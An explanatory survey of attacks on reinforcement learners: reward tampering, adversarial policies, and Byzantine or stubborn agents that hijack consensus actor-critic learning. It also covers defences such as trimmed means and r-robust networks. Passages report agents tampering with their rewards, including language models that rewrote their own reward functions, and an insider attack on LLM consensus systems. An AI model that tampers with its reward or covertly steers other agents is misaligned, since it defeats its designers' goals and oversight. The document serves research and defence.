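In reward tampering, the learner interferes with the process that produces its own reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward the designer intended from the reward the agent observes. Its running example is an agent that should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent could tamper with the reward function, for instance by rewriting the program so that rocks score points, or with the function's input, by making rocks look like diamonds to the camera. The paper excludes gaming from reward tampering, which it defines as exploiting a badly written reward function without influencing it.

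Reward tampering does not require an outside attacker, because an agent that maximises observed reward has a reason to tamper whenever doing so increases that reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tests this with bounded rewards that depend on keeping an internal need satisfied. Agents solved the DoorKey task in 71 of 80 training runs when they had no way to tamper, and in 2 of 80 when they were given an action that let them. Because the experimenters built in that action, the result shows what happens once tampering is easy, not how often agents would discover it. A review of language-model experiments, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), describes models that, after artificial training on increasingly exploitable tasks, rewrote their own reward functions in under 1% of trials.

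### Adversarial policies

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, asked whether an attacker could defeat a trained agent only by choosing how an opponent behaves, without directly altering the agent's inputs. The attacker controls one player in a two-player game against a victim whose policy is fixed. The attacker can see the victim's actions but not its weights.

In one of the games, a simulated humanoid (the victim) has to run past a blocker. An ordinary trained blocker stopped the victim 47% of the time, while the adversarial one stopped it 86% of the time without ever standing up, by lying on the ground in odd positions that made the victim stumble. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the victim, the victim won 99% of the time, which shows that the blocker had been winning by influencing what the victim saw, not by getting in its way.

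Those games were zero-sum, so one player's gain was the other's loss. In a cooperative game the idea is almost trivial, because a teammate can ruin the score by refusing to do its share. In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), the adversary collected no coins and every victim scored zero. The paper's method searches for adversaries that don't sabotage their own game. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, a fixed policy that scored 240 when paired with itself scored 4.6 with a partner found by this method.

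### Comparing the threats

The entries describe the standard version of each threat.

| Threat | Who acts | What changes | When | What limits the change | What stays trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | An outsider | The input to a trained model | Use | The size of the change; in a team, also the number of agents attacked | The policy and the true state of the world |
| Reward poisoning | An outsider | The rewards a learner sees | Training | The total change to the rewards | The learning algorithm, and the recorded states and actions |
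| Reward tampering | The learner itself | Its reward function, or the information that function receives | Whenever its actions can reach the reward process | What its actions can reach | The designer's intention and the algorithm that maximises observed reward |
| Adversarial policy | An opponent | The opponent's own actions | Use of the victim; the opponent trains beforehand | The rules and physics of the game | The victim's sensors and policy |
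| Deviating participant | A member of the network | Its reward, local step, messages, averaging or actions | Training | The number of adversaries | The honest agents' procedure and the links between them |

A deviating participant differs from the other three threats partly because it has a legitimate role in the procedure. Honest agents give its messages weight because they need information about its reward and can't get it any other way. An attacker can be an agent without having that role. In *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), two attacking agents use limited budgets to mislead two others about where they are. In one simulation, this cut the victims' reward to about 28% of its normal level. But no agent averages anything the attackers send, so the victims could exclude them without losing useful information.

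A deviating participant can also affect agents it has no link to, because its neighbours average its false values into the estimates they pass on. Suppose agents 1 to 4 stand in a line, each linked only to those beside it, and every estimate is 4. The Metropolis rule gives every link the weight 1/3. Agent 1 sends a false value of 13 once. If we ignore local steps, agent 2 moves to $(13+4+4)/3 = 7$. In the next round agent 3 moves to $(7+4+4)/3 = 5$, and in the round after that agent 4 moves to $(5+4+4)/3 \approx 4.33$. Agents 2 and 3 passed on the error even though they followed the rules. In the attack by Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, the unattacked agents keep their correct inputs, and their reactions may offset some of the harm.

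Finally, the deviating participant acts in the same environment as the honest agents. Its actions affect which states they visit and what rewards they receive, so even a truthful message from an honest neighbour describes an environment that the adversary has influenced. Figura and colleagues note that this is hard to resist because the honest agents don't know each other's policies. An outsider who only edits training records has no such influence on the environment.

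The deviating participant is unusual in having all three of these features, each of which occurs elsewhere on its own. Adversarial policies also act in a shared environment, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) mentions poisoning attacks that exploit information aggregation in federated reinforcement learning, where a server combines several learners' updates.

### Why the models count adversaries instead of measuring changes

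A limit on the size of a change needs a justification, such as keeping the change invisible to people or within the range of ordinary sensor error, and an original to measure the change from. Altered images and poisoned training records both have originals. For an agent's message, the only original is the message the agent could have computed honestly from its private reward. Its neighbours never see that honest message, and an agent that invents its messages may never compute it.

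Even if a limit on each message could be enforced, it would not limit the damage, because small errors accumulate. Take the five fully linked agents with rewards 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, whose estimates normally converge to 4. Agent 1 now follows every rule, but adds 0.1 to the estimate it puts into each round of averaging. This raises everyone's new estimate by $0.1/5 = 0.02$ per round, while the local steps that pull the estimates back towards 4 keep shrinking. With the earlier step sizes, $1/(t+1)$, and all estimates starting at 0, the shared estimate after $t$ rounds is

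$$4 + \frac{0.01\,t(t+3) - 4}{t+1}.$$

After 1,000 rounds that is about 14, and it keeps rising by roughly 0.01 per round.

A limit that shrinks with the step size would work. Such a limit already applies to an agent that only misreports its reward within fixed bounds, but not to a Byzantine agent.

The usual replacement is a limit on how many agents deviate. Figura and colleagues, for example, assume a maximum number of Byzantine agents among each honest agent's neighbours and put no limit on what those agents send. An honest agent can use this maximum to judge the values it receives. If at most one neighbour is adversarial, at least one of the two highest values must come from an honest neighbour, however extreme the other is.

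### Five borderline cases

*An attacker hacks an honest agent's sensor.* The agent still follows the procedure, so the attacker is an outsider. If the sensor slightly misreports the state to a trained policy, the false reading is an adversarial example. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares an attacker that alters observations without seeing them to one that spoofs GPS. If the sensor misreports the reward during training, this is reward poisoning. In both cases the neighbours receive false estimates, so the agent should count towards any limit on adversaries that the network relies on. Its true reward should still count in the team's goal, as a faulty robot's should.

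An agent that misreports its reward but averages properly is a deviating participant, because the procedure requires it to use its true reward. It sends the same messages as an honest agent whose reward sensor has been hacked. The two cases differ in who is responsible and in what else might happen, since an agent that lies about its reward could also start to lie in its messages or choose harmful actions.

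An agent that skips averaging is the clearest case of a deviating participant. It doesn't fit the labels of adversarial examples, poisoned data or reward tampering, because it need not falsify anything and checking its reward would reveal nothing wrong. It can also do far more damage than a bounded false reward.

An agent that tampers with its own reward but otherwise follows the rules is both a case of reward tampering and a deviating participant. The tampering produces a false number, which the network receives as a misreported reward. The harm depends on how the tampering works. If the agent fixes its reward at 10 whatever happens, then in a task that never ends, it adds the same amount to the team average under every policy. The ranking of policies then depends only on the other agents' rewards, so the team stops taking the tamperer's real task into account. The harm is worse if the agent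 has to keep pressing a lever to get the false reward. Suppose each press adds 50 to its observed reward. In a team of five, the average rises by 10, so the other four would learn to give up as much as 12.5 points each to keep the lever within its reach.

If somebody intercepts and changes a message between two honest agents during training, this is a Byzantine edge attack, and neither agent has deviated. After training, the message is an input to a fixed policy, so a small change to it is an adversarial example. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) tested attacks on trained agents that had learned to communicate. In two of the test environments, the attacks mostly delayed success, without significantly changing how well the team did its task. The effect of a message corrupted during training can last longer, because the receiver mixes the message into its estimates and passes it on.

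### Overlaps, and why the label changes the defence

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Lu and colleagues call their attack "state poisoning", but their victims follow fixed policies, so Ma and colleagues would class it as a test-time attack. Gleave and colleagues count their adversarial policies as a source of adversarial examples because they define the term broadly, as any input designed to cause a mistake. Training and use also overlap when an agent keeps learning after deployment. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), for example, the attacker corrupts a fraction of the rewards at test time, while the agent is still adapting to its task.

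Poisoning and Byzantine behaviour can also be mathematically equivalent. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) study personalised federated learning, where participants train their own models with the help of a server. They prove that, under certain learning guarantees, an attacker that sends arbitrary updates could achieve the same effect by supplying false data. The agent that could send any number by inventing large enough rewards is a simple case of the same idea. The equivalence doesn't extend to actions, because the participants in that setting don't take any.

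Even where the theory overlaps, a practitioner must still choose how to combine the agents' reports. Suppose five agents report their rewards, the true mean is 4, and agent 1 may have lied about its true reward of 1. The practitioner could average all five reports or use a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest reports before averaging.

| Agent 1 reports | Plain mean | Trimmed mean |
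|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.67 |
| 11 | 6 | 5.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,003.8 | 5.67 |

The plain mean is more accurate than the trimmed mean when the lie is small, because trimming discards information from honest participants, but it is useless when the lie can be arbitrarily large. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves something similar for distributed learning. If attackers can only falsify the labels on their training examples, and participants' data differ enough, the plain mean's error is of the best possible order. In that setting, defences built for arbitrary messages don't always do better.

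*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) shows that, for a broad class of distributed learning methods, the best guarantees available against Byzantine participants are also optimal against data poisoning, even though Byzantine participants are strictly more powerful. This is a reason to prepare for Byzantine behaviour anyway. It is compatible with the earlier comparison of particular filters with the mean, because it concerns the best achievable guarantees. Both results come from distributed learning without a shared environment, so they are only a guide to how a network of acting agents would fare.

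Whether authentication helps also depends on the type of attack. A digital signature lets a receiver reject a message that someone altered in transit, but it doesn't stop a participant from signing its own false estimate. Protecting the reward sensor helps against poisoning, but not against an agent that skips the averaging step.

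## What one agent can do by refusing to average

In the specification of the five-agent network, agent 1 follows every rule except the one about averaging. Figura and colleagues asked whether a single participant could stop the consensus actor-critic from converging or, worse, get the other agents to optimise a goal of its choosing. They prove in their attack paper that refusing to average is enough to do the second. The algorithm still converges and the agents still agree, but the honest agents learn policies that serve the adversary's reward, whether that reward is true or falsified.

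### Averaging with somebody who never moves

The attack builds on a known fact about plain averaging. If one agent keeps its value fixed while the others keep averaging, the others converge to that value.

Suppose five fully linked agents average with weights of 1/5 and learn nothing from rewards. Agent 1 holds $-10$ and never changes its value, while the other four start at 2. After one round the honest agents hold $(4\times2-10)/5=-0.4$. If agent 1 had averaged too, all five would hold $-0.4$ and their values would stop changing. Because agent 1 stays at $-10$, the honest agents move to $-2.32$ in the next round and $-3.86$ in the one after that. Their distance from agent 1 starts at 12 and shrinks by a fifth each round, so after 20 rounds it is about 0.14.

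A larger team only slows this down. With 99 honest agents and weights of 1/100, the distance would shrink by 1% per round instead of 20%, but it would still approach zero.

### Why small steps hand over control

In a network that learns, every local step gives the honest agents evidence from their own rewards, which works against the adversary's influence. The following calculation, which is not in the attack paper, shows how much this helps.

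Suppose $h$ honest agents and one stubborn adversary are all linked to each other, with equal weights $1/(h+1)$. They estimate a single number with a fixed step size $a$. The honest agents' rewards have mean $m$, and the adversary's reward is $q$. The adversary learns only from its own reward, so its estimate reaches $q$ and stays there.

If the honest agents all hold $x$ at the start of a round, honest agent $i$ moves to $x+a(r_i-x)$ in its local step. The average honest message is then $(1-a)x+am$. Each honest agent averages $h$ such messages with the adversary's $q$:

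$$x_{\text{new}}=\frac{h\left[(1-a)x+am\right]+q}{h+1}.$$

The estimate settles where $x_{\text{new}}=x$. Multiplying both sides by $h+1$ and collecting the terms in $x$ gives $x(1+ha)=ham+q$, so

$$x=\frac{ham+q}{1+ha}.$$

The honest estimates settle at a weighted average of $m$ and $q$, in which the adversary's share is $1/(1+ha)$. With $h=4$, $m=2$ and $q=-10$, they settle at $(0.4-10)/1.2=-8.0$ when $a=0.05$ and at $(0.008-10)/1.004\approx-9.95$ when $a=0.001$.

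Now suppose that agent 1's true reward is also 2, and that it claims $-10$ but averages properly. The common estimate then follows

$$x_{\text{new}}=(1-a)x+a\,\frac{4\times2-10}{5},$$

which settles at $-0.4$ whatever the step size. The same lie moves the team from 2 to $-0.4$ if the liar averages, and almost to $-10$ if it doesn't.

The step size makes the difference. In each round the honest estimates change by

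$$\frac{ha(m-x)+(q-x)}{h+1}.$$

Only the pull towards the honest rewards contains the factor $a$. If $a$ were 1, each honest agent would discard its old estimate in every round and send its latest reward, and the formula would give $-0.4$, the same as for a liar that averages. With a smaller $a$, the honest agents rely more on their existing estimates, which the adversary's value has been entering since the start.

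The convergence proof for honest agents requires step sizes that shrink to zero, and this requirement lets the adversary's share approach 100%. The next table gives the honest agents' estimate after averaging, using the step size $1/(t+1)$ in round $t$, as in the earlier example, and starting every estimate at 0.

| Round | Agent 1 is honest (reward 2) | Agent 1 claims $-10$ but averages | Agent 1 uses $-10$ and doesn't average |
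|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 1.82 | −0.36 | −5.20 |
| 100 | 1.98 | −0.40 | −9.43 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | −0.40 | −9.94 |

The last two columns match in round 1 because agent 1 sends $-5$ in both cases. They differ once the liar starts incorporating the others' estimates.

At a fixed step size, extra honest agents dilute the adversary's influence. With 400 honest agents, the estimate settles at 1.43 when $a=0.05$, quite close to the honest mean, but at $-6.57$ when $a=0.001$. If the steps keep shrinking, $ha$ goes to zero for a team of any size, so a large team only delays the adversary's effect.

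The formula probably understates the adversary's influence in realistic tasks. Agents average all their parameters in every round, but a local step changes only the parameters whose features are active in the current state. If a feature is active in one round out of a hundred, the honest agents' experience affects its parameter only a hundredth as strongly on average. At $a=0.05$, this raises the adversary's eventual share of that parameter from 83% to 99.8%. An adversary therefore has the most control over what the team learns about rare situations.

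In QD-learning, the averaging weight $\beta$ shrinks too, but the local weight $\alpha$ shrinks faster, so the adversary's share still grows. In the one-number example with full links, the same reasoning gives a share of $1/(1+\alpha/\beta)$. The conditions listed by Lee and Panagou allow $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to start out equal and fall as $1/(k+1)$ and $1/(k+1)^{0.4}$, where $k$ is the number of visits. At those rates, the adversary's share is about 98% after 1,000 visits.

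### The theorem on the estimates

Theorem 1 in the attack paper extends the result from one number to linear estimates of the team reward and the value function. It holds the policies fixed. Under its assumptions, every agent's parameters $\lambda^i_t$ and $v^i_t$ converge with probability one to the same limits, $\lambda_\theta$ and $v_\theta$, which are the only solutions to

$$F^\top D^{s,a}_\theta\left(\hat R^{\,j}-F\lambda_\theta\right)=0,$$

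$$\Phi^\top D^{s}_\theta\left(\hat R^{\,j}_\theta+\gamma P_\theta\Phi v_\theta-\Phi v_\theta\right)=0.$$

Here $j$ is the adversary. The matrix $F$ lists the features of every pair of state and joint action, and $\Phi$ lists the features of every state. The diagonal matrices $D$ contain the frequencies with which the agents visit those pairs and states, and $P_\theta$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The vector $\hat R^{\,j}$ is the adversary's average reward for each pair, and $\hat R^{\,j}_\theta$ is its average reward in each state under the current policies.

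In the first equation, the shared reward estimate is the best linear fit to the adversary's reward, with more weight on frequently visited pairs. In the second, the shared critic is the one an ordinary temporal-difference learner would find if it received the adversary's reward. Neither equation includes the honest agents' rewards. In Lee and Panagou's version without an attack, the same two equations hold with the team-average reward in place of the adversary's.

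Most of the theorem's assumptions come from Zhang and colleagues' result for honest networks, but two differ. The columns of the weight matrix no longer need to sum to one on average, since a stubborn agent makes that impossible. The theorem also assumes exactly one adversary, with a fixed reward to maximise.

The proof has three steps.

1. **The estimates stay bounded.** If an agent never averaged, its expected updates would pull its parameters towards a stable point set by its own reward. Averaging cannot carry the parameters outside the range that the agents already span. The estimates therefore cannot run off to infinity.

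2. **The adversary's estimates converge.** An agent that ignores its neighbours is an ordinary single learner. While the policies are fixed, nothing that the others estimate affects it, so its parameters converge to the values given by the two equations.

3. **Disagreement vanishes.** Averaging outweighs the shrinking local steps, so all agents, including the adversary, approach a common value. Since the adversary approaches $\lambda_\theta$ and $v_\theta$, the others must as well.

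The last step is also why the method works among honest agents. Agreement is useful when every agent contributes to the common value, but the proof that the agents will agree doesn't depend on who contributes.

In the first step, the paper argues for stability partly on the ground that the transition matrix $P_\theta$ has positive eigenvalues. This isn't true of every transition matrix. For example, a two-state chain that switches state with probability 0.9 has an eigenvalue of $-0.8$. Stability still holds, because averaging a function over the next state cannot increase its mean square under the long-run distribution of states, and multiplying by $\gamma$ then makes it strictly smaller.

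### Checking the mixing condition

The third step needs a condition on the weights. If $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones, the spectral norm of

$$\mathbb E\left[C_t^\top\left(I-\tfrac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)C_t\right]$$

must be below 1. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Here it limits how much disagreement, measured as the sum of squared deviations from the mean, can survive one round of averaging.

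In the five-agent network with stubborn agent 1, the weight matrix has one row $(1,0,0,0,0)$ and four rows with every entry equal to 1/5. Their difference is $d=(4/5,-1/5,-1/5,-1/5,-1/5)$, whose squared length is 0.8. The first row differs from the mean row by $\tfrac45d$, and each of the other four by $-\tfrac15d$. The matrix in the condition is therefore

$$\left(\tfrac{16}{25}+4\times\tfrac1{25}\right)dd^\top=0.8\,dd^\top,$$

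and its spectral norm is $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. The condition holds. In the example of plain averaging, the squared deviations fell from 115.2 to 73.7 in the first round, which is exactly this factor.

For some choices of weights, the condition fails even when the communication network is connected on average, contrary to a remark by Figura and colleagues. Suppose a stubborn agent is linked to ten honest agents, each of which is also linked to one outer honest agent that has no other neighbours. Every honest agent weights itself and its neighbours equally. If the stubborn agent holds 1 and the other twenty hold 0, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.95. After one round, the ten middle agents hold 1/3 while the outer ten still hold 0, and the sum has risen to 1.22. The spectral norm must therefore exceed 1, although the network is connected.

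This means that anyone applying the theorem to a sparse network should check the condition instead of relying on connectivity. But the honest agents in a fixed network of this kind still end up at the adversary's value, because that value keeps reaching all of them through their neighbours.

With two stubborn agents the condition always fails, because two agents that never change their values can never agree. If two of the five held $-10$ and 5, the three honest agents would settle at $-2.5$ as their steps shrank. An adversary that kept changing its goal would also fall outside the theorem. It could alternate between long stretches of sending 10 and long stretches of sending $-10$, which would move the honest estimates back and forth and stop them from converging.

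### From estimates to policies

Theorem 2 lets the policies change as well, on their slower timescale. Each agent's policy parameters converge with probability one to a stable resting point of

$$\dot\theta^i=\hat\Gamma^i\left[\mathbb E\left(\Delta_\theta\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i\mid s;\theta^i)\right)\right].$$

The dot stands for the rate of change, and $\hat\Gamma^i$ keeps the parameters inside a fixed bounded set. $\Delta_\theta$ is the error that guides the policy in the ordinary algorithm, computed here with $\lambda_\theta$ and $v_\theta$. Honest agents therefore follow the agreed update exactly, but their reward estimate now describes the adversary's reward.

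Suppose agent 2 can make a move that raises agent 1's reward by one point but lowers the rewards of agents 2, 3 and 4 by one point each. The team average falls by 0.4, as in the earlier example, so an honest team would learn to avoid the move. If agent 1 is stubborn, every agent's estimate of the change converges to $+1$ instead, and agent 2 learns to make the move even though it lowers its own reward. That reward enters only through the local step, which averaging soon outweighs. By the one-number formula, applied to this change in reward, a fixed step size would have to be larger than 1/3 for the honest agents' estimate of the move to turn negative.

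The claim that the network "maximises the adversary's objective" needs two qualifications. The policies climb to a local optimum, so the adversary may get less than the best possible return. The estimates must also be able to represent the adversary's rewards. If two joint actions have identical features, no choice of $\lambda$ can assign them different rewards, so the adversary cannot teach the team to prefer one to the other. All agents use the same features, so the choice of features limits the goals that an adversary can teach. At the resting point, away from the edges of the bounded set, the equation requires only that the average product of the estimated temporal-difference error and the policy gradient be zero. Individual errors can remain large, although the paper describes the estimated error itself as zero there.

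An agent that refuses to average also doesn't need to exaggerate a false reward as much. In the earlier three-route example, agent 1 lured the robots into the blocked corridor by claiming a reward of 100. If agent 1 is stubborn, any false reward that ranks the corridor first is enough.

### The grid-world experiment

To test the attack, Figura and colleagues trained the five agents on the six-by-six grid, with and without the adversary, for 200 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each. Each agent used neural networks with two hidden layers for its policy, its critic and its reward estimate.

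Without an adversary, all five agents reached their targets in the final positions shown in the paper. With agent 1 as the adversary, only agent 1 reached its target. It quickly learned a near-optimal policy, while the other four did much worse than they had without an adversary. The reward estimates converged in both cases, but more slowly under attack. The paper presents the results as learning curves and does not report how many times the authors repeated the training.

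Nearly all of the others' loss must come from agent 1's messages. Its actions can explain little of the loss, because it heads for its own target in both cases and affects the others physically only by colliding with them.

However, the totals per episode exaggerate the difference. An episode ends early only if all agents reach their targets. An agent that starts five cells away and walks straight to its target collects $-4-3-2-1=-10$ and then nothing more. One that stays five cells away for 1,000 steps collects $-5{,}000$. A single agent that never reaches its target therefore makes the whole team's total look very bad.

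A more serious limitation is the adversary's goal. Agent 1's reward depends on its own position and its collisions, so the other agents can help it only by keeping out of its way. If they had fully adopted its goal, as the theorem predicts, they would have no reason to look for their own targets. But they would also miss their targets if they had failed to learn anything, so the result is consistent with either a takeover or a breakdown in learning. The experiment also uses neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, on one small task.

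The follow-up by Figura and colleagues provides better evidence. It uses the same kind of grid with a directed communication network, trains for 10,000 episodes of 20 steps, and averages results over five random seeds. The maximum experience is 200,000 steps, the same as in 200 episodes of 1,000 steps, but the shorter episodes are too short to accumulate an enormous penalty. The greedy agent, which sends but doesn't receive, again led the undefended honest agents to maximise its objective and perform poorly for the team.

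The strategic agent in that paper provides a more direct test for a takeover, because the honest agents' own movements do affect the goal it teaches. It drove them to minimise their own returns, which we would not expect from a breakdown in learning alone. This adversary differs slightly from the one in Theorem 2, since it has global knowledge and uses a separate critic to guide its own actions.

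In these tests, each undefended agent used its neighbours' messages to work out how large those neighbours' prediction errors were, then averaged the errors instead of averaging parameters in the original way. With a single parameter, the two procedures give the same result, so the one-number formula still applies, but with many parameters they differ. The tests changed the procedure and involved some of the same researchers, so they are a variation on the first experiment rather than an independent replication.

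### Recent tests of related attacks

The closest recent experiment is in Lee and Panagou's actor-critic paper from September 2026. They ran Zhang and colleagues' original algorithm on ten simulated robots that had to form a circle around a landmark. An attacker corrupted one or two of agent 1's links by adding a positive offset to the parameters in transit. Over five random seeds, with 10,000 episodes of 35 steps each, the unprotected team under attack ended with visibly lower rewards than the team that was not attacked.

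This confirms that plain averaging is fragile on a second task and in a larger team. It doesn't repeat the takeover, because all ten agents followed the rules. An offset message still contains the sender's honest estimate, so it carries information about the sender's reward, whereas a stubborn agent's message contains nothing from any other agent. Their proof of convergence appears to borrow the attack paper's first and third steps, on boundedness and agreement. Those steps work equally well for a defence that ensures the agents agree on the right value.

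Aldawsari and Pournaras (2025), in *Optimization under Attack*, cite the takeover result but study a different kind of system. Each agent picks one plan from a finite list, such as a household choosing when to run its appliances, and the system's performance depends on the sum of the plans. A selfish agent gives more weight to its own comfort than to that performance. They varied the number of selfish agents, how selfish they were and their positions in the network, and found that the system withstood them under some conditions and collapsed under others. A selfish household's plan counts toward the sum, but unlike in consensus learning, the other households don't adopt its preferences as their estimate of the common good.

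In some systems an adversary gains more by preventing agreement. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) trains an insider among language-model agents trying to reach a joint decision, and rewards it for keeping the others divided or delaying their consensus. The stubborn agent in a consensus actor-critic instead needs the honest agents to keep agreeing with each other, because that is how it controls them.

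## Choosing how many adversaries, where they sit and what they know

The takeover theorem covers exactly one adversary that never averages. A designer protecting a network can't count on facing only one such adversary, but any guarantee still needs limits on the adversaries: how many identities they hold, where they sit, what they know and whether their behaviour ever settles. If the real adversaries exceed a limit, the guarantee that depends on it no longer applies.

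### Who counts as a participant

Limits on the number of adversaries apply to identities, so the designer must first decide what counts as an identity. LeBlanc and colleagues use a fixed list of nodes, and Figura and colleagues use a fixed set of agents, so no one can join later in either model.

Suppose four honest agents hold 2, 3, 6 and 8, and an adversary sends 100. A trimmed mean that discards one value at each end gives $(3+6+8)/3 \approx 5.67$. If the adversary registers three more identities and sends 100 from each, the trimmed mean rises to $(3+6+8+3\times100)/6 \approx 52.8$, even with only one attacker. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

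Digital signatures don't stop one machine from posing as several agents, because it can create a key for each and sign with all of them. Somebody has to control admission, for instance by issuing one certificate per robot, or make each extra identity hard to obtain. Without signatures, one radio transmitter could also impersonate several honest agents, and each impersonated agent would have to count as an adversary.

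### A total limit or a local one

An F-total limit allows at most $F$ adversaries in the whole network. An F-local limit allows at most $F$ among the neighbours of each honest agent and doesn't restrict the total directly. LeBlanc and colleagues require the local limit to hold at all times. This matters for moving robots, because two adversaries that start far apart can later move close to the same honest robot.

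The $F$-local limit allows each honest agent at most $F$ adversarial neighbours. Any $F$ adversaries satisfy it wherever they sit, so it is more permissive than a limit of $F$ adversaries in the whole network. Suppose 70 agents stand in a line, each linked to the three agents on either side. If agents 4, 11, 18 and so on up to 67 are adversaries, there are ten in total, but each honest agent has only one as a neighbour, so the local limit holds with $F=1$. Two adversaries at positions 11 and 12 would break the limit, because agent 13 would hear from both.

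A local limit therefore suits failures that happen independently. If each agent in the line fails with probability 1%, there is about a 16% chance that at least two fail, but only about a 4% chance that some honest agent has two failed neighbours. An attacker who can choose targets would pick neighbouring agents. A shared power supply or a faulty batch of hardware can also cause failures close together. If a designer sees such clusters in maintenance records, a small local limit is probably wrong.

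A fixed $F$ is awkward when some agents have many more neighbours than others. One adversary makes up 25% of the neighbours of an agent with four neighbours, but 0.5% for an agent with 200. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore also define a limit on the fraction of each honest agent's neighbours that may be adversarial.

It isn't always obvious which limit a guarantee uses. The abstract of Figura and colleagues' resilient-learning paper limits the number of adversaries in each neighbourhood, but the theorem's formal assumption limits the number in the whole network. The later journal version, *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Ye, Figura and colleagues, 2024), states the total limit in the abstract as well. Anyone relying on the theorem should assume the total limit.

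### Whether the network has enough links

Honest agents usually defend themselves by ignoring extreme values, which also discards some honest information. Whether enough honest information still gets through depends on how the agents are connected. A group of agents is $r$-reachable if at least one member has $r$ or more neighbours outside the group. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-empty groups with no members in common, at least one is $r$-reachable.

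*A Notion of Robustness in Complex Networks* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2015) gives the standard condition. If each honest agent has at most $F$ adversarial neighbours (the $F$-local limit) and the network is $(2F+1)$-robust, honest agents that ignore the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest values they receive will agree on a value within the range of their starting values. An agent with $2F+1$ neighbours outside its group ignores at most $2F$ of them, so it always uses at least one outside value.

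In a fully linked network of $n$ agents, the hardest case is a split into two halves. The smaller half has at most $n/2$ members, so each member has at least $n/2$ neighbours outside it. The network is therefore $n/2$-robust, rounded up. For one adversary, the condition requires 3-robustness:

- With five agents, the groups have two and three members. Each agent in the pair has three neighbours outside it, so the network is 3-robust.
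- With four agents, both groups can have two members. Each agent then has only two neighbours outside its group, so the network is only 2-robust.

The same calculation gives a minimum of $4F+1$ fully linked agents, which is nine for two adversaries and thirteen for three. Rearranging the links cannot lower this minimum, because *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) gives $n/2$, rounded up, as the maximum robustness of any network of $n$ agents. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows that an $r$-robust network needs at least $3r(r-1)/2$ links. For $r=3$ that is nine, so a team of five can drop at most one of its ten possible links.

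The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose three honest agents hold 0, 4 and 8, and a fourth, adversarial agent linked to all of them can send any values. Each honest agent ignores the highest value above its own and the lowest value below its own. The agents at 0 and 8 therefore always keep the 4 and move towards each other. The honest agents can thus reach plain agreement despite the adversary, although Figura and colleagues' learning theorem doesn't cover this four-agent network.

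A well-connected network can still have low robustness. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram describe a network of two equal groups in which each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and exactly one agent in the other. With twenty agents, the network has 100 links, and an attacker would have to remove ten agents to disconnect it. Yet it is only 1-robust, because no agent has more than one neighbour outside its own group. If one group holds 0, the other holds 10, and every agent ignores one extreme value at each end, each agent ignores its only outside neighbour and the groups never agree, even with no adversary present.

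Zhang, Fata and Sundaram also prove that checking whether a general network is $r$-robust is coNP-complete. Given two groups that are both too isolated, anyone can quickly verify that a network is not $r$-robust. There is no known equivalent quick way to verify that a network is $r$-robust, and a checking method that was fast on every network would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof in their preprint, *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), applies to $r \ge 2$. For $r=1$, the network only has to be connected, which is easy to check.

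Five agents form 90 pairs of groups, which a computer can check immediately. Twenty agents form about 1.7 billion pairs, and fifty form about $3.6\times10^{23}$. *Determining r-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2018) gives an exact method that avoids listing every pair. *A Sample-Based Algorithm for Approximately Testing r-Robustness of a Digraph* (2022) gives an approximate method that uses random samples. The problem remains hard with either method.

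Lee and Panagou argue that this difficulty limits the use of robustness conditions in large networks. The difficulty is a serious problem when the links already exist or keep changing, but less so when the designer can choose them. If a network is $r$-robust and a new agent joins with links to any $r$ existing agents, the larger network is also $r$-robust. A 20-agent network built this way from five fully linked agents needs only $10+15\times3=55$ links to be 3-robust. The 70-agent line has the same structure, with 205 links. If its ten adversaries were treated as a total limit of $F=10$, the network would have to be 21-robust, which would take at least 630 links.

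### Who knows F, and whether the adversaries stay the same

In Figura and colleagues' model, the honest agents don't know which agents are adversaries or how many there are. But the algorithm takes an upper limit on that number as an input, so someone has to choose the limit.

If the limit $F$ is too high for the network, honest agents may fail to agree even when nobody deviates. According to Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, agreement without adversaries is guaranteed exactly when the network is $(F+1)$-robust. Five fully linked agents therefore still agree with $F=2$, but not always with $F=3$. A trial without adversaries can show that the limit is too high, but not that it is too low.

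The fraction of adversaries a system can tolerate depends on the task. In Aldawsari and Pournaras' simulations, a system of 1,000 households kept its costs low with up to 30% selfish agents, provided that each gave less than 80% of the weight to its own comfort. A data-sharing system with 72 participants kept its costs low only with fewer than 20% selfish agents, each giving less than 20% of the weight to its own interest. Costs also tended to be higher when the selfish agents were deeper in the tree-shaped network, but the deeper layers mostly contained more agents, so the effect of position is hard to separate from the effect of number. The percentages from these simulations don't carry over to consensus learning.

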